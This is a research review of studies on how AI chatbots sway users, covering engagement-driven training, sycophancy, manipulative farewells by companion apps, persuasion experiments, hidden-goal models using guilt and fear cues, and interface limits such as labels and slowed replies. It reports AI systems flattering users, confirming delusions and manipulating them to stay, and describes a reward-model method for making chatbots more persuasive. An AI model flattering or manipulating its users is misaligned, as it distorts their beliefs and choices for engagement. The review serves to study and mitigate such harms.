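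Relying less on users' direct ratings doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to manipulate them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 generations of models. Meta considered signals from users too noisy to serve as the main reward and relied mostly on trained annotators. However, those annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the project's stated goal was to increase engagement. In week-long trials with real users, seven of the eight new models increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These gains show that a company can train for engagement successfully without feeding users' ratings directly into the reward. They aren't evidence of manipulation, since people also return to characters they enjoy.

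Nie and colleagues used two signals from users to choose training examples: a thumbs-up, and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. A reply would count as a success on the second signal whether it answered the user's question so well that she asked another or made her feel too guilty to leave.

### When most people prefer flattery

In the worked example, 98% of users disliked flattery. Evidence from personal advice suggests that this figure was too high. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) compared 11 AI models, including products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with human advisers. On average, the models affirmed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did.

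One part of the comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models still took the poster's side in 51% of cases. The models also affirmed 47% of a set of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The tested models included GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, so the rates may differ for current products.

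Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds of chat. Participants who received approval were 62%, 43% and 25% more convinced that they were right in the three experiments, and 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were smallest in the live chat, the experiment closest to ordinary use, but were still clear after a single conversation.

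Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the approving model more and, in the live chat, were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Those told it came from an AI system trusted it less, but its approval influenced them just as much.

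The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the preference may therefore come from disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. This makes little difference for training, since the approving reply gets the higher score either way. But it makes it harder to tell how much flattery changed people's minds, because part of the gap may come from disapproving replies that made people doubt themselves.

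If the 98% in the worked example rated flattery at 0.77 instead of 0.50, which is 10% above honesty, then flattering everyone would average about 0.77 and easily beat the other policies. An auditor would find this in any small sample of conversations, but it would be hard to get the company to change a behaviour that nearly all its users reward. Training for approval can thus fail by producing either general flattery, which is easy to find but popular, or targeted flattery, which affects few people and is hard to find.

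### Saying goodbye to a companion app

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, also looked for manipulation in products already on sale, studying how companion chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user who chatted for four rounds and then said it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps, and two of the researchers checked each reply for emotional manipulation.

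| App | Farewell replies with emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's widely repeated figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Replies implying that the user was neglecting the chatbot made up 21% of the manipulative ones, or about 8% of all replies from the five apps. In some replies, the character described physically holding the user back.

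The audit shows that the behaviour is common but not what causes it. The cause could be training, hidden system instructions, or the personality of a character that another user designed. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship. But the audit can't show how the apps treat someone who has talked to them every night for a year, because its simulated users had only just met the characters.

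De Freitas and colleagues tested these farewells by paying 1,161 adults to chat with a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages on average. After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five tactics increased the time people stayed. The paper's headline figure is an increase of up to 14 times, but the effect seems smaller when expressed in seconds.

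Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the more forceful ones, as people told the chatbot off. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and guilt had no measurable effect, perhaps because participants had only just met the companion. In about three quarters of 250 conversations that continued past the farewell, the person repeated that they were leaving. A company that measured only engagement would count all of these exchanges as gains.

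### A catalogue of dark patterns

Farewell messages are one of many designs that can work against users. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, lists 37 dark patterns, which are deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. The report groups them under data collection, misleading information, engagement, false emotional connection and pressure to spend money, including disguised advertising.

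Some examples are subtle. ChatGPT has shown a reminder to take a break whose design encouraged users to continue, with a large black button marked "keep chatting" and the alternative, "This was helpful", in small plain text. ChatGPT has also ended replies by offering to reveal something interesting if the user asks. Replika rewards users who log in on consecutive days.

Joshi and colleagues, like Klenk, count harmful designs even if nobody intended them. Their report reviews earlier research and gives illustrations, but it doesn't measure how often each pattern occurs. Some entries would be hard to apply. For example, when asked about furniture, ChatGPT and Claude requested the room's dimensions. Joshi and colleagues class this as a way of drawing out personal data, although a good interior designer would ask the same thing.

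The report also considers chatbots that exploit users at vulnerable moments, the behaviour closest to what Williams and colleagues produced in their simulations. Joshi and colleagues say they have no evidence that companies currently use this tactic, though they think a system trained for engagement could end up using it. The lack of evidence is less reassuring here than it would be for general flattery, because targeted behaviour is hard to find in a general sample.

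### Does trust keep users longer than flattery?

Companies have commercial reasons to avoid this manipulation. An assistant that flatters people into bad decisions may lose their trust, and the company loses revenue if they leave. If lasting trust does more to keep customers than pleasant conversation, companies that train for short-term approval are making a business mistake, and competition should correct it.

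Some evidence suggests that manipulation can backfire. In their final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a farewell from an invented companion app and asked them to rate, on a 100-point scale, whether they would consider giving up the app. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the chatbot pleaded that it existed only for the user, and 74 after it described grabbing the user's arm. Obvious flattery can also backfire, as it did with OpenAI's April 2025 update, which the company withdrew within days.

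But the "one more thing" message scored only 43, not significantly different from the neutral farewell. Participants did recognise it as more manipulative, but it didn't bother them enough to make them want to leave. This tactic had also kept people talking the longest, so competition may discourage clumsy manipulation but not the most effective kind.

Other evidence links users' approval with retention. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of their first-day replies had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For a thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. They controlled for first-day use, but this is still a correlation, and people who find the assistant useful probably both approve of it more and come back more often. The result also doesn't show whether users gave hearts for flattery or for good advice. Experiments by Cheng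 and colleagues did isolate the model's approval of the user's behaviour. The approving model had the advantage, but the experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they came back.

None of these studies follows users for more than two weeks, and trust might take months to decline. A company could settle much of the question by randomly giving users an honest or a flattering version of its assistant and comparing subscriptions after a year. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem, because developers benefit when flattery increases engagement.

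Even if more trusted assistants do win out in the long run, that might not protect the people most at risk. In the worked example, training favours a version of Juniper that is honest with 98% of its users and would deserve their trust, but the 2% it isn't honest with might trust it the most.

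## How far AI conversations change beliefs and behaviour

Training can teach an assistant to flatter, mislead or delay its users, but how much this matters depends on how far a conversation can change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Researchers have mostly measured this by paying people to talk with an AI model instructed to change their minds. Two AI companies have also searched their users' ordinary conversations for signs of harm.

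### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular side, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges over nine minutes.

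The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They report the difference in percentage points (pp), so an effect of 10 pp means that people ended up, on average, ten points closer to the model's side than the control group did. Talking with a model moved people 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model.

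Larger models were only slightly more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the computation used for general training. The gain was similar (1.8 points) among open models that the researchers had given identical conversational training, so size itself probably helps. Among AI companies' finished products, which differ in their post-training, size was not reliably linked to persuasion.

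Post-training often mattered more than scale. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 percentage points further than its August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. The researchers' trend line predicts a gain of 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers couldn't say which change in training was responsible, because OpenAI's methods are not public.

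The researchers also trained chatbots to be more persuasive. Using 56,283 earlier conversations, they built a reward model that predicted how far each possible reply would shift a person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. For open models, this increased the opinion shift by an average of 2.3 percentage points. It raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the much larger August version of GPT-4o. The largest increase in persuasiveness from post-training was 51%. The method added only about 0.6 points for companies' finished products, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

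A regulator who inspected only the largest models would therefore miss some very persuasive ones. Anyone with a modest budget could train a small open model this way, and no company safeguard would stop them.

The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 percentage points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Some strategies from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the plain instruction.

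Personalisation had little effect. The researchers tried telling the model what the person thought and why, and training it on details such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.4 pp, and no method added more than 1 pp. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to treat gullible users differently. A model that knows someone craves approval can predict which behaviour he will reward, but knowing that he is a 45-year-old Labour voter may not help it much in choosing an argument about rail fares. Participants in the personalisation tests also didn't have months of private conversations stored in the model's memory, as a Juniper user might.

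The more persuasive models were less accurate. The researchers used another AI model to assess 466,769 claims, checked its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers, and found 81% of the claims accurate. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the persuasive effect was 15.9 percentage points and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

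The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of the number of claims. When instructed to use facts and evidence, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and a model making that many claims may run out of accurate ones.

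### Contests with human experts

If persuasion depends on volume, an AI model should have an advantage over any human, because it can write hundreds of words in a second. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which reports four experiments involving 18,978 conversations and an audience of 6,923 people. Audience members typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI model. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and the political experiments used the facts-and-evidence strategy that had worked best before. This time the control group also talked to an AI model, but about a neutral topic.

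| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Even so, no individual human persuader in any group had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking with an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

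Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back for coaching, and 43 took part. Over two four-hour sessions they could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. They learned to write more like it, using 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 pp, which could easily be chance. Measured against the AI conversations from the same experiment, their deficit fell from 6.0 pp before coaching to 4.1 pp afterwards. (The 4.6 pp in the table is smaller than 6.0 because it pools several experiments.)

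### Slowing the AI down

In the same experiment, the researchers tested whether the AI's remaining lead came from throughput, the amount of text a system delivers in a given time. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and answered in under a second. The researchers added a version of the AI with a target of 51 words per reply and a delay of about 92 seconds.

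Imposing the delay was simple, since the software could hold each reply back for a randomly varied time. The word limit was harder, because models often wrote more or less than their instructions asked for. The researchers solved this by setting a new target every day. If E is the debaters' average length, M the model's average so far, and p the share of the conversations already collected, then the target for the next day is

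(E − p × M) / (1 − p).

If the model has averaged 60 words instead of 51 halfway through the experiment, the new target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words. Averaging 42 words in the second half would bring the overall average to 51. The slowed AI actually averaged 55 words, slightly fewer than the coached debaters' 59.

With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 pp to zero. The margin of error runs from 1.7 pp behind them to 1.6 pp ahead, so a small difference in either direction is possible. The slowed AI was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the unrestricted one, although people had about the same number of exchanges with both. This is strong evidence that an interface constraint can make a system less persuasive without changing the underlying model.

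The most likely explanation is that the slowed AI had less room for facts. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Based on average lengths, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words in an unrestricted conversation and about 350 in a slowed one. The slowed AI therefore made more claims per hundred words, but not enough to make up for its shorter replies. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Their scores for the strength of the AI's arguments and for how much they had learned both dropped by about 12 points, while scores for feeling understood and for enjoyment dropped by about half as much.

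Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at spotting errors, as the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied. The researchers didn't vary the number of claims directly, so these results don't prove that making more claims causes greater persuasion.

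The test also cannot separate the effect of length from that of delay, because nobody received short replies immediately or long replies after a wait. A 92-second wait alone might reduce persuasion by giving a person time to think of objections. A designer who wanted to use only one of the limits would therefore have to guess at its effect.

The slowed AI still moved people by nearly 10 percentage points, about as much as some of the world's best debaters did. Unlike a debater, a chatbot working at that pace can hold millions of conversations at once.

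### Giving money

Participants can change their answer on a rating scale without giving anything up. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some talked with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Others talked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation achieves.

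The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control group, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more, over three times the canvassers' increase. More people donated after talking with the AI, and those who gave donated more. The sums were tiny, and the money came from a bonus participants had just received. People who give away part of such a bonus may not be any easier to persuade to set up a monthly direct debit. The canvassers also had to type, which removed any advantage they have in person.

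### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In a longer follow-up in September 2026, they re-surveyed 2,782 people from the political experiments, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had been asked for donations received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

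Together, the two follow-ups suggest that most of the change disappears quickly and the rest fades slowly. If an effect kept losing 60% of its size every month, only about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months. The comparison is rough because the follow-ups used different models and different people.

The persistence of the AI's effect is weak evidence against the idea that it bypassed people's reasoning. Psychologists expect opinions that people form without much thought to fade sooner, so if the AI had won by giving people no chance to think, its effect should have faded faster than the humans'. Instead, the share of the AI's effect that lasted was at least as large. The evidence is weak because so little of the human effect was left to compare.

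### Manipulative cues and changed minds

The political experiments measured how far people's views shifted, and the researchers had mostly told the models to use facts, so the results provide little evidence about tactics such as guilt and fear. In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues examined those tactics directly in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

The participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, money or health. In the policy experiments, they gave their opinion of a proposal, and the model tried to persuade them to support or oppose it. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake real bonus money on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two fictional food supplements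 and could give up some of their bonus for a trial.

A third of the participants talked with a model instructed to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked with a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, but no instruction to manipulate. That model was explicitly told not to deceive. The remaining third read cards that favoured one side.

The researchers used another AI model to search every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups.

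The 8.8% is troubling because it shows that merely having something to sell may lead a model to manipulate users. But every model in the study had a hidden goal, so the study contains no figure for ordinary use, where an assistant is just answering questions.

Using more cues did not reliably make a model more persuasive. In the policy experiments, the model instructed to manipulate used cues more than three times as often as the other model, but the two were about equally successful at changing opinions and getting people to sign petitions. Both did better than the cards on these measures, but neither clearly did better on donations.

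Among the individual cues, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with a lower chance of agreement, while attacks on other groups and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with a higher one. This doesn't show that guilt is ineffective. The model may have used it when a participant was already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the appeals to guilt and the lack of agreement. The researchers also tested many combinations without correcting for false positives.

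An auditor can't estimate harm by counting cues, then, and can't clear a product because its cues are rare.

The model's effectiveness varied widely by setting and was highest with money and lowest with health. In the health experiments, people who talked with the model that had only a hidden goal were less likely than people who read the cards to become firmer in their initial preference. Participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on this topic, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. The cards may also have been unusually convincing, because they presented their claims as reviews from a focus group. If so, the weak result reflects the strength of the cards as much as any weakness in Gemini. In all three settings, the comparison with one-sided cards measures only the effect a conversation has beyond that of biased text, so the conversation's total effect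 could be considerably larger.

Participants in India also responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to commit to an action on health and policy, even though fewer became firmer in their opinions. Testing an assistant only in Britain would therefore give a company a poor idea of its effects in India.

### What the companies find in ordinary conversations

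*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues), published by Anthropic in January 2026, is the largest study so far of possible harm in everyday AI use. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations and the researchers saw only ratings and summaries.

The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment. A conversation disempowers someone if it makes her beliefs less accurate, replaces her own value judgements, or leads her to act against her values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so they mainly rated the potential for these outcomes, from none to severe. They also looked for signs that one of these outcomes had occurred, such as a user returning to say she regretted sending a message Claude had written.

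| Type of disempowerment | A severe case | Rate of severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user leaves moral questions to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

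The last column includes conversations with moderate potential, so it can exceed the rate of severe potential. Milder cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type, according to Anthropic's summary.

Rates vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% in software development, which makes up around 40% of Claude's use. A companion app or a general assistant with few programmers among its users could have a much higher overall rate.

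Sharma and colleagues found that the false beliefs usually came from users rather than Claude. A user might suggest that relatives were spying on him, for example, and Claude's emphatic agreement would lead him to suggest something more elaborate. In other conversations, people asked what to text a partner and sent Claude's wording unchanged. Anthropic stresses that users were not passive victims of manipulation, since they asked for these answers. If manipulation means hidden influence, that probably rules it out in many cases. But a user who asks "am I crazy?" is asking for an honest opinion, which automatic agreement doesn't give him.

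Users also gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell why. Claude may have changed, people may have begun to trust it with more personal questions, or different people may have been leaving ratings.

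These rates could be too low. Many people who regret following Claude's advice won't return to say so, and someone who believes a falsehood doesn't know there is anything to report. The study rated each conversation separately, so it would also miss dependence that built up gradually over months.

But the rates could be too high, because even a small error rate can inflate the count of a rare event. A rate of 1 in 1,300 amounts to about 1,150 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the AI model that rated them wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 750 of those 1,150 would be errors. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. The rates are best read as rough estimates, and they come from a company studying its own product with its own models.

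OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports similar figures for ChatGPT, with about 0.15% of users in a given week and 0.03% of messages showing possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These signs included attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The share of messages is lower because even very attached users send many messages about other things.

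OpenAI warns that its estimates may change considerably and that its method flags some harmless conversations, because a stricter one would miss too many real cases. The clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable. OpenAI's figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts conversations instead of people and looks for different things. Attachment to ChatGPT isn't evidence of manipulation, though a person who prefers it to her friends may be easier to influence.

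### Why experiments and ordinary use may differ

The experiments have comparison groups, so they can show that a conversation changed someone's mind, but they took place under unusual conditions. The companies' figures describe ordinary conditions, but without a comparison group they can't show whether someone who sent an angry message after talking to Claude would have sent it anyway.

The experiments probably overstate the effect of an ordinary conversation. Researchers chose the topic, told the model to persuade, and paid people to take part. Outside a study, few people will spend fifteen minutes debating housing policy with a chatbot that disagrees with them, and those who do can leave at any time. They also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns. In all the main results, participants rated their views again as soon as the conversation ended, when its effect was strongest.

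Ordinary users also talk to assistants that nobody has told to persuade them. If a user asks how a tax works, the conversation probably changes her opinion of the tax less than one in an experiment would, and may not push it in any particular direction. But this depends on the developer. An advertiser's contract or a line in the hidden system instructions could give the assistant a goal like the ones Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini.

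Other features of the experiments make them likely to understate the effect. The participants were talking to an unfamiliar assistant, whereas many people have used the same one every day for years and trust it. They also had little at stake, because researchers can't ethically try to talk someone out of taking her medicine and instead use invented supplements and £1 bonuses. Nobody knows whether the results carry over to decisions people care about. It might be harder to change someone's mind about a marriage than about a bus subsidy. But people who ask a chatbot about their marriage are often distressed and looking for guidance, and Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with vulnerable users were more likely to show signs of disempowerment.

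Repeated conversations could matter even more. Nearly all the experiments measure the effect of a single conversation on an issue, and that effect mostly fades. Discussing the news with Juniper every evening might renew the effect before it fades, or the user might tire of hearing the same view and stop listening. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions for future research.

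A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few people. An average shift of 2 percentage points might mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in twenty moved by 40 points and nobody else moved. The difference may not matter much in a political survey, but if the belief is that a user's family is plotting against him, the second case is far worse. An experiment on volunteers who are mostly well could miss such effects entirely.

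## Constraints on interaction: how they work and what they cost

Hackenburg and colleagues eliminated an AI system's advantage over trained debaters by making it write less and answer more slowly, without changing the model. Developers can limit a product in many other ways, but the evidence for these limits is uneven. Telling users that they are talking to an AI, a measure regulators have favoured, does almost nothing to reduce persuasion, while some less familiar measures reduce it much more.

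### Labels and disclosures

An AI label should keep people from trusting a program the way they would trust a person. The developer puts it on the screen, so anyone can check for it by opening the app, and it hardly inconveniences users. Since August 2026, EU law has required chatbot providers to tell users they are interacting with an AI.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people find a message less persuasive when it is labeled as AI-written. GPT-4o wrote messages arguing for four policies that few people hold strong views on, such as letting American colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by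 9.74 percentage points on average. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but the messages changed views in that group as much as among people who saw no label, to within 2 points. Older participants were a partial exception, since messages labeled as AI-written persuaded them less than messages labeled as human-written.

Labels looked more promising in earlier research. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which people rated AI-labelled arguments as less persuasive, or their source as less competent. The two sets of results are consistent if people rate a labelled message lower but still change their minds. Gallegos and colleagues point out that ratings of a political message don't reliably track its effect on opinion.

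A conversation might be different, because the user has time to think about what she is dealing with. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The policies were chosen because AI persuasion had worked well on them before. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide its goal.

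The chatbot moved the first group by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale, the second by 13.1, and the third, which was told the chatbot's purpose, by only 6.3. The plain label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of each group knew they had been talking to an AI, and almost 30% of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one. People hadn't known the chatbot's purpose, and those who learned of it argued back more. They didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group without a notice.

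The halving may overstate what an honest disclosure would do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the whole card, including the line about orders to conceal an aim, so they can't say how much of the effect came from that line. Most people would distrust anyone with such orders, and a campaign that isn't concealing its aim might lose less. The effect could also wear off once people have seen the card repeatedly.

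Checking whether a card is true is also harder than seeing that it is there, because only someone with access to the hidden system instructions can do it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and auditable. Disclosure mainly disadvantages the sponsor. Participants who saw the full card found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. A health agency that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might face the same reaction.

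### Human-like voices and claimed feelings

A user can know that Juniper is a program and still feel that it cares about her. Limits on human-like display are meant to prevent this, for example by forbidding the assistant to claim feelings or giving it a plainer voice. They belong in the system instructions and the voice design. An outsider can test them by opening some accounts and asking Juniper a few hundred times whether it missed the user.

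The main experiment on voice is a joint trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything the participant liked). At the end, the researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

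The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported small benefits from voice. After controlling for time spent, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence. Controlling for time is questionable here, though, because the voice itself affected how long people stayed. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56, and engaging-voice users 6.16. In a revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from the experimental conditions.

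That result gives regulators no reason to expect that banning expressive voices would make people less lonely. But it doesn't show that human-like display is harmless. Participants used an assigned assistant for five minutes a day, which is very different from spending an evening with a companion they chose and named. Every group also used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how a month without one would have affected them.

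Evidence on the opposite design, making a chatbot seem more human, is also limited. PsyPost describes a study in which people disclosed more about themselves to a chatbot introduced as human, but the study had only 22 participants.

UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that researchers who studied dependence on chatbots think regular reminders during the chat that the companion isn't human could help, partly because some users don't realise that the character isn't real. But Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could increase the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. In remarks quoted by The Independent, Campos-Castillo says that people may confide in a chatbot because they believe a non-human won't judge or tease them.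 If so, a reminder would draw attention to what attracts them to the chatbot.

The trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr supports the sceptics on one point, since almost all participants already knew they were talking to an AI. But it recruited ordinary adults for a short political chat, so it provides little evidence about confused or very young users. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves accept that a well-worded reminder at the right moment may be useful. It would therefore make more sense to remind users who show signs of confusion than to remind everyone every hour.

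### Warmth and flattery

A developer can limit flattery through the reward signal, the example conversations used in post-training, or, more cheaply, the system instructions. This is difficult because people want kindness as well as flattery, and a model may learn the two together.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this on five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same, and trained each model on the result. They then compared the warm models with the originals on questions that had checkable answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

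The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

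Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Warm replies were shorter on average, but a gap of 6.99 points remained after adjusting for length. Warmth itself is the most likely cause, although the "warm" and "cold" texts may differ in other ways.

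Changing a model's system instructions has a weaker effect than training it. In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the same researchers instructed two of the models to be warm. Errors rose again, by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs, but less consistently than after training. A company that trained its assistant to be warm may not be able to remove the added errors by instructing it to be accurate.

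These results make the limit on warmth unusual, because it may improve the product's answers. However, Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer approving replies, so a company that removes approval should expect complaints.

Some users want to hear disagreement. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of overit, a chatbot that challenges people's beliefs about a past relationship. After a week, people who had one session with it were less distressed than people who only filled in questionnaires. Some participants found its directness uncomfortable and others valued it. The comparison group had no chatbot, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of directness, but it does show that an assistant can help people after a breakup while contradicting them.

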